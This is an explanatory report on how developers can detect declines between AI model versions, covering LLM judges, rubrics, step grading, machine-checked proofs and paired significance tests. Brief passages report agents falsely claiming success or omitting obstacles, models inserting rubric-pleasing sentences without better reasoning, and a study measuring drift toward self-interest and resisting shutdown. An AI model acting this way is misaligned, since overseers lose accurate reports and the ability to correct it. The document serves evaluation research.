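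An evaluator can also create the obstacle by deleting a file that the task needs, then check whether the AI's report mentions the missing file. As with planted errors, this test needs controls, so some tasks should keep all their files.

### What each design catches and costs

| Design | Catches | Misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| More tests written by hand | Edge cases that the author thinks of | Cases nobody thought of | Programmers' time for each task |
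| Generated inputs, compared with a trusted program | Rare inputs and unintended changes in behavior | Faults that the trusted program shares; poor code quality | A trusted program, and time to judge the differences |
| Hidden tests | Code written to pass the tests the model can see | Whatever the tests leave out, and answers the model remembers | New private problems as old ones leak |
| Maintainer review | Fixes that miss the point; code that is hard to maintain | Subtle faults that take a test to reveal | Expert time, and verdicts that vary |
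| Comparing the agent's report with its log | False claims of success and unreported obstacles | Wrong code that the agent honestly believes is right | Little, once someone has written the program |

The second design is especially useful for detecting a decline, because the old version of the system can take the place of the trusted program. The developer gives both versions the same tasks, then generates tests to find inputs on which their solutions behave differently. A programmer reads only the pairs of solutions that differ and decides which one is right, without knowing which version wrote it.

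If two versions differed about as often as the AI patches and the human fixes did in Wang and colleagues' study, a programmer would have to examine around 30 of every 100 pairs, and in many of them neither solution would be clearly wrong. Generating the tests also takes a lot of computing. PatchDiff requested up to 100 test files per patch, before repairs, although it used a small, cheap model to write them. The method also can't find a fault that both versions share, but this matters less here than in an ordinary audit because such a fault isn't part of the decline.

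## How can weak reasoning be found in analysis, legal writing and mathematics?

An evaluator can run a program or compare a summary with its source, but an argument often has no single correct version to compare it with. Two competent analysts may reach the same conclusion through different arguments, or reasonably disagree about it. Checking only the conclusion misses bad reasoning that happens to reach a right answer.

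Suppose a model has to advise a call center on whether to offer a training course to all its staff. Its files contain these invented facts:

- Thirty staff volunteered for the course and took it in March, while thirty others did not.
- In February the average call took 12 minutes in both groups. In April it took 9 minutes in the course group and 9.5 minutes in the other.
- The whole center switched to faster software in March.
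- The course pays for itself if it shortens calls by at least 0.4 minutes.

One version of the model writes:

> Calls fell from 12 to 9 minutes among staff who took the course. They also fell to 9.5 minutes among the other staff, because everyone got new software in March. The course therefore saved about half a minute per call, which is more than the 0.4 minutes needed to cover its cost. We recommend offering it to all staff.

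A later version writes:

> The month after staff took the course, their calls fell from 12 to 9 minutes, a reduction of 25%. The course therefore saved about three minutes per call, more than the 0.4 minutes needed to cover its cost. We recommend offering it to all staff.

Both memos make the same recommendation, and the files support it. But the later memo attributes savings from the new software to the course, and so overstates the course's savings sixfold. If the course had cost twice as much, the same reasoning would have led to a bad purchase.

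Both memos would pass if graded against an answer key that listed only the right recommendation. Someone checking each claim would find support for the call times, the 25% and the 0.4 minutes, and could object only to the three minutes. A careful reader without the files might ask what happened to the other staff, but couldn't know that the model had the answer and left it out.

### Research ideas in plain and inflated prose

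Research proposals are a good test of whether a judge can separate an argument from its presentation, because nobody has yet done the work that would prove the proposals right or wrong. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces SciStyleBench, a benchmark built from 600 ideas in machine-learning conference papers. A language model wrote 15 variants of each idea.

Nine of the variants were meant to keep the scientific content fixed. They include a paraphrase, a plain version, an overconfident one, and one that combines a grand vision with claims of novelty and practical promise. The other six remove the substance, introduce a logical flaw or add useful detail, and three of these also change the style. The benchmark can therefore test whether a judge's assessment changes when only the style does, and whether it changes when the substance does.

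LLM judges scored every variant for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigor and clarity. The researchers measured sensitivity to style with this formula, averaged over ideas and criteria:

|(styled score − plain score) − (paraphrase score − plain score)|

The plain score cancels, so the measure is the average difference in score between a restyled idea and its paraphrase. Two other measures cover substance. One is how often the judge scores the stronger of two versions higher, and the other is how often it scores a strong idea in plain prose above a weak one in persuasive prose. A tie counts as a failure in both.

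| Judge | Literature supplied | Sensitivity to style | Stronger version scored higher | Strong plain idea beat weak persuasive one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | None | 0.78 | 86% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | None | 0.49 | 76% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50 abstracts related to the idea | 0.20 | 40% | 42% |
| OpenReviewer | None | 0.49 | 16% | 61% |
| OpenReviewer | Abstracts from the same field | 0.08 | 0% | 0% |

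OpenReviewer is a small model trained to review scientific papers. When given abstracts from the field, it was hardly affected by style, but it never scored a stronger version above a weaker one. It evidently gave almost everything the same score. Giving DeepSeek-V3.2 related abstracts more than halved its sensitivity to style, but also nearly halved its success at recognizing the stronger idea.

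Across the four general-purpose judges and three literature settings, the stronger version got the higher score only 50% of the time. This doesn't mean the judges were guessing, because ties count as failures and one old model, Llama 3.1 8B, almost never passed. Without that model, the average is 62%.

The style results probably overstate the bias. The average sensitivity across all five criteria was 0.57, but this includes 1.19 for clarity, and a clarity score should change when the writing does. Without clarity, the average is about 0.41. The measure also doesn't distinguish increases in score from decreases, so a judge that scored the same text differently on each reading would look biased even with no preference for any style. Some rewrites also changed the science. People who checked a sample found that 92.5% of the restyled ideas kept their substance, but only 87.5% did in the most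 heavily promoted style.

Even small shifts can matter when a judge chooses which ideas to fund. When Ji and colleagues ranked all 600 ideas, restyling them changed 4.6% of the top 5 and 15.9% of the top 30, or nearly five ideas in the latter case.

Telling the judges to think about style before scoring barely helped, and they then gave the stronger version the higher score 55% of the time. Adding a small model that identifies an idea's style and warns the judge about it raised this to 76%. But that model was trained on 2,000 examples built around the benchmark's own style categories, so it may do less well with other kinds of persuasive writing. Ji and colleagues also didn't test any leading commercial models.

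### Research that people graded by hand

People who know the work well can judge finished research more thoroughly than a language model can judge a proposal. Epoch AI has tried this with tasks from its own staff's jobs. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment planning (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Each model had its own workspace and about as much background information as a new employee, and got one attempt at each task without human help.

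*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scored AI outputs by the share of rubric items they met, using the standards that Epoch applies to its employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. The paper counts this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of these outputs if an employee had submitted them. It also warns that models may earn most of their points on the easier items. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments.

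One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes shows how accurate numbers can support a false conclusion. In a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. If a limit like this cut off 22% of runs at random, a model that could solve 70% of a set of problems would appear to solve only about 55%, even if every figure in the report matched the logs.

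This kind of flaw is hard to find from the write-up alone. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), a study of research by AI agents, concludes that the automated paper reviewer it used cannot be trusted on its own. In the same study, reviewers with access to the artifacts behind each paper found three recurring kinds of failure. In Epoch's example, the useful artifact is the record of runs, where an unusual number of blank answers should prompt someone to check the output limit.

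Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the employee standard. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the hand-graded tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

GPT-6 Astra had also scored 65% in October, although its successor ranks higher on the index. If the tasks and rubrics stayed the same, the update improved the benchmark results but not this kind of work. However, 11 tasks with one attempt at each are too few to establish that with much precision. If the gap between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error on the average gap would be about 17 points.

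Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work. A developer who used the new version of a model to grade that version's analysis might therefore get good scores even if the analysis was weak.

Grading skills separately can reveal differences that an average hides. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models' research plans with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. If an update improved study design but worsened the choice of questions, a single grade for "research quality" might not change.

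When research has a measurable result, an evaluator can partly avoid judging the prose. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a technique for training models that would match one from a human paper the agents had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement. The article's subtitle is "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", and an evaluator can check such a claim against the measured improvement. The measurement doesn't show whether the agent's explanation of *why* its technique works is sound.

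### A legal exam with and without an answer key

Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, tested three models on the entrance exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. The exam is useful here because only one of its two parts has an answer key. Candidates first answer 50 multiple-choice questions about the law, then have two hours to write a judgment on a case.

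The models were GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik 11B. All three got satisfactory scores on the multiple-choice questions, but none passed the written part, which the official examining committee marked. The researchers list invented information, incorrect citations of the law and weak logical argument among the models' main limitations. Newer models have since overtaken all three.

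An LLM judge also assessed the written judgments, and its verdicts often differed from the committee's even though it compared each text with a reference answer. A legal judgment can depart from the reference answer and still be sound, or resemble it closely and misapply one provision.

The researchers had prepared by running the models on five past exams. The results were fairly good and gave little warning that every model would fail the real written exam. One exam with a few candidates is far too small a sample to estimate an LLM judge's false acceptance rate, but the same split appeared in earlier research on Brazil's bar exam, which Karp and colleagues describe. Models passed the multiple-choice stage, but legal specialists found their written work incomplete, incoherent or procedurally faulty.

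A steady multiple-choice score is therefore weak evidence that a new version of a legal assistant writes legal arguments as good as the old version's. But some parts of a judgment have definite answers, such as whether the appeal arrived before the deadline. Karp and colleagues proposed scoring these formal questions separately, with ordinary measures of accuracy. Experts can then spend their time on the parts that need interpretation, such as whether a precedent applies to the facts.

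### Mathematics and the grading of steps

Weak reasoning can be missed in mathematics too, even though most exam problems have one right answer. Suppose a problem asks for the sum of all the solutions of *x*² = 5*x*. A student divides both sides by *x*, gets *x* = 5 and gives 5 as the sum. The answer is right, but the division is invalid when *x* = 0, so the student missed that solution. A program that compares only final answers would give full marks.

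A grader who scores each step would catch this. The marking scheme might give one mark for rearranging the equation as *x*(*x* − 5) = 0, one for finding both solutions, and one for adding them. The student would get no marks, or perhaps one from a generous grader for the correct sum.

LLM judges can't yet be relied on to find weak reasoning. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu et al., 2026) collected 224 exam answers by high-school students to 14 problems, with expert marks for each step. The judges received the problem, the student's solution and a reference solution with a step-by-step marking scheme. Language models imitating students produced another 224 solutions, which the experts marked in the same way. When a judge's mark is off by two, the judge has usually either credited an important step that was missing or overlooked one that was there.

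| Judge | Exact mark, student's solution | Off by two or more, student's solution | Exact mark, machine-written solution | Off by two or more, machine-written solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% | 57.8% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% | 67.6% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% | 51.6% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% | 37.4% | 43.4% |

The marking scheme was clear enough to apply. When a second person marked 50 of the students' answers, the two people gave the same mark 82% of the time and never differed by two or more points.

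Gemini 3 Pro made 64 large errors in grading the students' work. In 26 cases, it mainly misjudged how heavily to penalize a mistake, often giving partial credit for reasoning that wasn't there. In another 20, it was too lenient about gaps in logic. The remaining 18 involved skipped steps or unusual formatting. A judge that grades this way would be poor at detecting when a model had started to leave gaps in its proofs, because it would tend to fill them in.

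Tidier writing corrected few of Gemini's large marking errors. The researchers took 72 answers that Gemini had marked wrongly by at least two points and rewrote each in a standard format, keeping the student's logic. After the rewrite, 64 of the 72 marks (88.9%) were still wrong by at least two points, and only two were correct. Some marks would probably have become more accurate on a second marking anyway, because the researchers had selected Gemini's worst results. Style may therefore explain even less of the error than these figures suggest.

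Bad grading has causes besides surface form. Judges that aren't misled by an untidy layout can still fail to follow an unusual argument. Mao and colleagues found that students' mistakes were more varied than machine-written ones, and that the students' faulty steps were much harder for a small language model to predict. This may partly explain the judges' difficulty, though the experiment doesn't prove it.

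The difference matters for audits with planted errors, because a judge may catch errors invented by a language model more easily than a person's. It matters less to a developer comparing two versions of a model, since all the work being graded is machine-written. Even on machine-written work, though, the best judge was off by two or more marks on about one solution in eight.

Better instructions did not close the gap. When Gemini was prompted to verify the steps before scoring, its rate of large errors on students' work rose from 28.7% to 34.8%. Having several models vote gave a rate of 31.2%. Even with two marked examples from the same problem, Gemini and Qwen both stayed below 40% exact agreement. These models date from late 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones may grade better.

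### What a machine-checked proof settles

Proof assistants such as Lean remove most of the judgment from grading a proof. Someone writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules, regardless of tone or layout. The student's division by *x* would fail because the rule for canceling *x* requires a proof that *x* is not zero.

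In the approval formula, the false acceptance rate is close to zero, so the measured change is the share of sound proofs accepted multiplied by the change in accuracy. That share may be well below 100%, because a model can have a valid argument that it cannot write in Lean.

The check establishes only that the formal statement is true, and that statement may not be the intended one. Lean defines subtraction on the natural numbers so that it never goes below zero, so it accepts a proof that 3 − 5 = 0. A theorem can also be true only because its assumptions contradict each other, since any conclusion follows from contradictory assumptions.

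A person therefore has to read the formal statement, but not the whole proof. When comparing two versions of a model, the evaluator should fix the statements in advance so that the newer version can't score better by stating easier theorems. The evaluator also has to confirm that the proof contains no placeholders for unfinished steps and adds no axioms.

Even then, the test covers only formal proofs. A model's explanations of its mathematics in ordinary English can get worse while its Lean proofs stay correct. A proof assistant also can't determine whether a training course or new software made phone calls shorter.

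### A rubric for the call-center memo

For an argument like the memo, an expert can turn a vague question about quality into smaller ones with clearer answers. The expert reads the files and writes the rubric before seeing any memo, so that a fluent argument doesn't influence what it asks for. Here is one for the call center:

| Type | Item | Earlier memo | Later memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | Gives the right call times for the course group | Yes | Yes |
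| Fact | Gives the right break-even point | Yes | Yes |
| Counter-evidence | Reports that calls also got shorter among the other staff | Yes | No |
| Counter-evidence | Mentions the new software | Yes | No |
| Counter-evidence | Notes that the course group were volunteers | No | No |
| Inference | Separates the effect of the course from other causes | Yes | No |
| Inference | Compares its estimate with the break-even point | Yes | Yes |
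| Conclusion | Recommends offering the course | Yes | Yes |

The earlier memo meets seven of the eight rubric items and the later one meets four. A judge asked for an overall score might easily give both 8 out of 10, because they have the same structure, tone and recommendation. The rubric results also show that the later memo's facts and conclusion are as good as before, but that it fails to account for evidence against its argument and makes a bad inference as a result.

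No item gives credit for clear writing or a professional layout. Those qualities matter to readers, and an evaluator can score them separately, but adding them to this total would let good presentation make up for a missing comparison. Requiring the grader to quote the sentence that earns each point makes it harder to give credit for a step the memo never took. Gemini often gave such credit when grading the students' solutions.

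The evaluator must decide whether a right conclusion earns a point if the reasoning behind it is wrong. Withholding the point would lower the later memo's score to three out of eight and stop a lucky guess from earning credit, but it would also penalize the same mistake twice. Either rule can work for comparing two versions if the evaluator chooses it beforehand and applies it to both.

The total can still hide the problem if the rubric has many easy items. Suppose the files were longer and the rubric had another 22 items about facts, all of which both memos met. The scores would be 29 and 26 out of 30, a fall of 10 percentage points instead of 37.5. Hong and colleagues pointed out this weakness in their own 65% scores. Reporting each type of item separately avoids it, and so does marking a few items as essential and failing any memo that misses one.

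### Where rubrics fail

A rubric can't detect a flaw that its author didn't think of. For example, people who volunteer for a course may be keener to improve than their colleagues, so even the half-minute saving is uncertain. If the expert had overlooked this, the rubric would have had only seven items, and the earlier memo would have met them all. To reduce this risk, an expert can read some outputs without the rubric, add an item for any new flaw, and grade both versions again.

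An item that is too specific rejects good work. If the sixth item required the memo to subtract one group's improvement from the other's, it would fail an analyst who separated the two causes with another valid calculation. The item should describe what the argument has to achieve instead of prescribing a method.

Models can also satisfy a rubric item without doing the reasoning it is meant to test. The later memo could add that "new software may also have played a part" and still credit the course with all three minutes. It would gain the point for mentioning the software, but its argument would be no better. If a developer trains a model on rubric scores, the model may learn to include such sentences routinely. The scores would then rise while the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

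The results also depend on who applies the rubric. Feuer and colleagues found that LLM judges gave closely related scores to criteria that were meant to be separate, and in *RealMath-Eval* the judges gave many wrong marks despite having a detailed marking scheme. Yes-or-no items with quotations leave less room for a general impression, but the evaluator should still test the grader by planting a flaw that affects only one item. If the scores for several unrelated items also fall, the grader is not treating them separately.

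Good rubrics take a lot of expert work. *The AI Productivity Index* (2025) is a benchmark of professional tasks from four jobs. The tasks would take an expert an average of 2.7 hours. An expert wrote each task, and a reviewer approved it or sent it back. The expert then wrote a rubric, which a reviewer also checked. A company with its own specialized work would have to do something similar, and repeat it whenever the work changed.

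Experts may also disagree about whether an item is met, or whether it belongs in the rubric. Having two people mark a sample independently will show how often this happens. The graders in Mao and colleagues' study disagreed by at least one mark on 18% of answers, even though they had a detailed marking scheme and worked in a subject where claims are definitely true or false. Lawyers deciding whether a precedent applies would presumably disagree more.

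### Changing the evidence

Another way to test an argument is to change the facts it depends on. Su did this with agents that write rulings, altering the source material to see whether the ruling changed. For the call center, an evaluator could give the model several versions of the files that differ only in the April call time of staff who did not take the course:

| April call time without the course | Estimated saving from the course | Right recommendation | Recommendation if the model ignores this group |
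|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 minutes | 0.5 minutes | Offer it | Offer it |
| 12.0 minutes | 3.0 minutes | Offer it | Offer it |
| 9.1 minutes | 0.1 minutes | Don't offer it | Offer it |

A model that ignores the comparison group will give the same advice in all three cases, and in the last case that advice is wrong. The flaw was hidden in the original files, but it now produces an error that a developer can catch with a simple answer key, without anyone having to judge how persuasive the memo is. The developer can create hundreds of such cases by changing the numbers.

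The same approach works for some legal questions. Moving an appeal's arrival date to just after the deadline should change the outcome, however strong the rest of the case is. In mathematics, asking for the *product* of the solutions of *x*² = 5*x* instead of their sum would expose the student who divided by *x*, since the right answer is 0 and the student would give 5.

The evaluator also needs control edits that should not affect the recommendation, such as renaming the software. Without them, a model that changed its recommendation after every edit would appear to be responding to the evidence. The files must also stay consistent after each edit. If a table gives the new call time but a chart still shows the old one, the model may reasonably disregard both.

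The method tests only the evidence that the evaluator thought to change, and it works only when that evidence determines the right answer. In many legal and analytical questions, no single piece of evidence does. A judgment may rest on five considerations, none of them decisive, so removing one should weaken the argument without reversing it. An expert then has to read both versions and decide whether the argument has weakened by the right amount.

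## How small a decline can an evaluation detect?

Suppose a developer has 1,000 questions and a reliable way to mark each answer right or wrong. The old version of its model gets 800 right and the new version gets 780. The new version may be worse, or it may have scored lower by chance on a few questions that are hard for both versions. The two totals are weak evidence either way, but the developer can learn much more from the same test if it kept the result for every question.

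### Equal scores, different answers

A model's total score can stay about the same while many of its individual answers change. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues at Microsoft, 2024) compared compressed language models with the originals and counted *flips*, answers that went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Six ways of quantizing a model (storing its numbers less precisely) changed accuracy on seven standard tests by no more than about two points. Five of the six still caused many flips, in one case in 13.6% of answers.

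The gains nearly match the losses, even though any change to a right answer makes it wrong and, on a question with four options, only one of the three possible changes to a wrong answer makes it right. This is because the gap in probability between a model's two most likely options is usually smaller when the model is wrong. For Llama 2 70B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gap averaged 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Compression adds a little noise, which mostly changes answers where the gap is small. At one 4-bit setting, 5.0% of that model's right answers changed, compared with 13.2% of its wrong ones, and a changed wrong answer typically had a better than one-in-three chance of becoming right.

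Dutta and colleagues argue that a compressed model is meant to replace the original without anyone noticing, so developers should measure how much its behavior differs from the original's, as well as measuring its accuracy. They also found that models with many flips got significantly lower scores from a GPT-4 judge on open-ended conversations. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) applies the same idea to single questions, treating disagreement between copies of a model as a possible warning about the answer.

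### Counting only the answers that changed

A flip rate has no direction, so it can't establish whether a model got worse. For that, the developer has to count the two kinds of flip separately. In the example, the results might break down like this:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 740 | 60 |
| Old version wrong | 40 | 160 |

The 900 questions with the same result both times say nothing about which version is better. If the two versions were equally good, each of the other 100 would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of 60 or more heads in 100 tosses is 0.028, so a split this uneven would be fairly surprising. In general, if *b* answers became wrong and *c* became right,

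*p* = P(at least *b* heads in *b* + *c* fair tosses)

This is the exact one-sided McNemar test, called one-sided because it tests only for declines. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapted it from a method that Quinn McNemar published in 1947.

Suppose one version of a model answers 80% of 1,000 questions correctly, and a later version answers 78% of the same questions correctly. A developer who treated the scores as coming from two separate sets of questions would get a one-sided *p*-value of about 0.14, and might reasonably dismiss the difference. But that calculation allows for the chance that one version got harder questions, which can't explain the difference when both answered the same ones. Comparing the versions question by question cuts the standard error of the difference from 1.8 percentage points to 1.0.

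### Which declines did the test find?

Kübler and colleagues at Amazon tried the method on altered versions of several open models. They used six benchmarks with 25,282 items in total, except for the 70B model, where they used five benchmarks with 20,282 items.

| Version tested | Became wrong | Became right | Flip rate | Fall in accuracy | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, unchanged, run again | 163 | 168 | 1.3% | −0.02 points | 0.63 |
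| Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit weights (FP8) | 1,095 | 1,106 | 8.7% | −0.04 points | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit attention | 1,241 | 1,042 | 9.0% | 0.79 points | 0.00002 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 8-bit attention | 453 | 395 | 4.2% | 0.29 points | 0.025 |

The second and third rows give the clearest reason not to rely on flips alone, since their flip rates are nearly the same but only one version lost accuracy. Flips also occur when the model is unchanged. Running it again, or on different hardware or software, flipped 1.3% to 2.8% of results, because computers round each calculation and the order of the calculations can vary. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) similarly reports that conversions of image-recognition models changed 2.4% to 4.1% of decisions even when they preserved accuracy, and that two conversions that differed only in their calibration data disagreed about as often.

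Flip rates are still useful for measuring how much change users will see, but they need a comparison with an unchanged model and can't replace the counts of *b* and *c*.

The paper's statement that its tests can detect declines of 0.3% is based on the 0.29-point fall. The test flagged that fall, but with the same number of items and the same flip rate, a true decline of 0.3 points would produce a significant result only about two times in three.

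With several benchmarks, the developer also has to decide how to combine them. Kübler and colleagues propose three ways:

- The pooled test adds up all the flips as if they came from one large benchmark. It works best when a decline affects every task.
- The max-drop test takes the benchmark with the most significant decline and works out how often chance alone would produce one that extreme somewhere in the set. It works best when only one task has suffered.
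- Fisher's method combines the separate *p*-values, and does reasonably well in both cases.

The choice of test changed the result for one compressed version of the 8B model. It lost only 0.11 points overall and passed the pooled test (*p* = 0.21), but failed the other two (*p* = 0.01 for both). Most of the evidence came from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where 17 answers became wrong and 4 became right. This may reflect a real loss in one subject, or it may be luck. The researchers tested 17 versions in three ways each, and raising an alarm whenever any of the three *p*-values falls below 5% could give a false alarm rate as high as 15% per version.

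A developer can also save money by dropping questions that never flip. Kübler and colleagues ran the 8B model ten times on 12,032 questions with some randomness, and found that nearly half of the questions always had the same result. The remaining questions accounted for 86% to 89% of the flips that two compressed versions produced. This method suits compression, which mostly changes answers the model was already unsure of. It is riskier for other updates, because it removes the questions the old version always got right, and a new fault could affect those.

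Running each question many times also helps, but only if the evaluator averages each question's runs before testing for a decline. Counting ten runs of one question as ten questions makes the result look more certain than it is. For averages and other graded scores, Kübler and colleagues use a permutation test. It randomly swaps the two versions' scores on each question many times and counts how often the swapped scores produce a decline as large as the observed one. On one benchmark, the test gave a *p*-value of 0.0014 for a small decline, compared with 0.047 when they first reduced each score to pass or fail.

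### Planning the size of the test

Before running a test, a developer should know how small a decline it could detect. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (Zhuang, Li and Fan, 2026) gives a formula for this, adapted from older medical statistics. Each item scores +1 if the answer became wrong, −1 if it became right and 0 if its result stayed the same. The average score is the fall in accuracy, *δ*. If *ρ* is the share of items whose result changed, the variance of each score is *ρ* − *δ*², which is at most *ρ*. With *m* items, the standard error of the average is therefore at most √(*ρ*/*m*).

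For significance at the 5% level in a two-sided test, the measured change must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To clear that bar 80% of the time, the true change must be another 0.84 standard errors further out. The *minimum detectable effect* is therefore at most

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(*ρ* / *m*)

| Items | 5% of answers flip | 10% flip | 20% flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.3 points | 8.9 points | 12.5 points |
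| 1,000 | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 4.0 points |
| 10,000 | 0.6 points | 0.9 points | 1.3 points |
| 87,000 | 0.2 points | 0.3 points | 0.4 points |

Halving the detectable decline takes four times as many items. A one-sided test can detect a slightly smaller decline than a two-sided test. With 1,000 items, 10% of which flip, it lowers the detectable decline from 2.8 points to 2.5. More flips make a decline of a given size harder to detect because they add noise.

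The formula assumes that the items are independent. A test with 30 questions in six wordings each has 180 items but gives much less information than 180 separate questions would.

Zhuang and colleagues compared four models with their 4-bit versions on four benchmarks, using 500 questions each time. Assuming that 10% of answers flipped, the minimum detectable effect was 4.0 points, and all 16 differences were smaller than that. A trial of this size can't establish that compression is harmless, since it would often miss a loss of two or three points.

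An observed difference below 4.0 points can still be statistically significant, because the minimum detectable effect is a planning figure. The largest observed difference, 3.2 points, would have a *p*-value of about 0.02 under the same assumption, though the largest of 16 differences will often have a low *p*-value by chance. The researchers could not run the proper paired test because they had not kept the result for each question.

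They recommend writing down five things before a test begins: which items the result will cover, the significance level and power, the highest flip rate expected, the resulting minimum detectable effect, and a commitment to keep every item's result. If the measured flip rate is higher than expected, the evaluator recalculates the minimum detectable effect. They also recommend fixing the wording of the prompt, since different wordings moved MMLU scores by 2 to 10 points in their trial. The trial used only 50 questions, so much of that movement was probably chance.

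### What an imperfect grader does to these figures

All of this assumes perfect marking. By the approval formula, an imperfect grader multiplies the true change by its discrimination. It can also add flips of its own, by accepting a wrong answer from one version and rejecting an equally wrong answer from the other. If *ρ*₉ is the share of items on which the grader's verdict changes, the minimum detectable effect is roughly

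2.8 × √(*ρ*₉ / *m*) / discrimination

The table below applies this to 1,000 items, with the same pattern of flips as in the example. In the third column, the grader always gives both answers the same verdict when both are right or both are wrong. In the last column, it errs independently on each answer.

| Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Detectable decline, repeated verdicts | Detectable decline, fresh mistakes |
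|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 2.8 points | 2.8 points |
| 95% | 15% | 3.2 points | 4.9 points |
| 90% | 65% | 6.9 points | 17.5 points |

Real graders probably fall between the two columns. With the weakest grader in the table, an evaluation would need about 6,000 to 39,000 items to detect a decline of 2.8 points.

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, Kaplan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 rate answers from 1 to 7. The unmodified model answered every prompt twice, so any average difference between the two sets was noise. The rating typically changed by about 0.3 points when the judge rated the same answer again, and by about 1 point when it rated a second answer from the same model. The judge accounted for only 8% to 12% of the noise, and Kaplan concludes that more prompts would improve precision but a better judge would not.

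That is true of noise but not of blind spots, since a judge that gave every answer a 7 would add no noise and would miss every decline. Kaplan's judge, however, never gave 6 or more to an answer that a program had marked wrong. But it graded small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a strong judge may find it much harder to catch the mistakes of a model as capable as itself.

### When an overall score misses the change

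The same alteration can damage some kinds of work much more than others. When Kaplan stored the numbers of Qwen2.5-7B in 3 bits instead of 16, ratings fell by 0.1 points for arithmetic word problems, 0.5 for English prose, 0.8 for code, 0.9 for Chinese prose and 1.1 for a set of hard mathematical and programming problems. A developer who tested only arithmetic would have seen almost no decline. The 4-bit version showed no loss overall, and Kaplan could say so with some confidence because the plan had specified in advance that a version counted as equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for its difference lay within 0.3 points of zero. Failing to find a significant difference is much weaker evidence of equivalence, since a test that is too small will also fail to find one.

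Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, applied the approach to changes in behavior, such as whether a model seeks more resources than its task needs or accepts being shut down. Kaplan trained two small models on 6,000 answers to medical questions and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behavior, training on only harmful answers lowered the overall share of acceptable answers by 2.6 percentage points, which could easily have been chance. On self-interest alone, the share fell by about 18 points. Because picking an area for its large effect tends to overstate that effect, Kaplan wrote new questions for the main experiment, where the share fell by 12 points.

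With 30 questions in six wordings each, the main experiment could reliably detect a shift in self-interest of about 3 points in Qwen3.5-9B when the model reasoned before answering, and 6.5 to 8 points when it did not. For Llama 3.1 8B, the shift had to be 8 to 11 points. These are representative values from comparisons that found little or no drift.

Reasoning also hid much of the change. The table shows Qwen's results. The fall in acceptable answers is relative to the same model trained only on correct advice.

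| Harmful share of training | Fall on self-interest, reasoning on | Fall on self-interest, reasoning off | Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | Harmful medical answers, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | 4.7 points | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | 0.9 points | 15.0 points | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | 1.2 points | 30.4 points | 2% | 42% |
| 100% | 12.1 points | 42.9 points | 7% | 54% |

Letting the model reason for only 256 tokens, which usually cut it off before it had finished, removed most of the fall at the 75% level. Kaplan suggests that the training mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning first, because the training examples contained no reasoning, or that reasoning allows the model's earlier safety training to take effect again.

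The medical columns come closest to measuring a decline in substance, and their figures are probably too low. The grader recognized only 77% of answers known to be harmful, so the 54% in the last row suggests a true rate of around 70%. Still, these were deliberate changes to small models, and the experiment mostly measured behavior rather than the quality of ordinary work. Users who always leave reasoning on would also have seen little of the harm at the lower levels. That harm could appear if someone later shortens the reasoning to save time or money, as Anthropic did when it lowered Claude Code's default effort.

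### Has the model changed, or has it got worse?

A customer who uses a model through a company's servers may not know when the company replaces the model. Some tests can detect a replacement very cheaply, but they don't measure quality.

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for short prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. At the lowest randomness setting, a model picks between the tied tokens unpredictably. Even a tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time. The method records 50 replies to each of five such prompts, then later collects three more replies to each and compares them with the originals. Given one altered and one unaltered model, it rated the altered one as more changed about 90% of the time.

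The researchers monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Checking a service hourly costs about 50 cents a year. One provider, Together AI, confirmed one of the changes in its changelog. It had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer one with 14 billion parameters, which may well have been an improvement.

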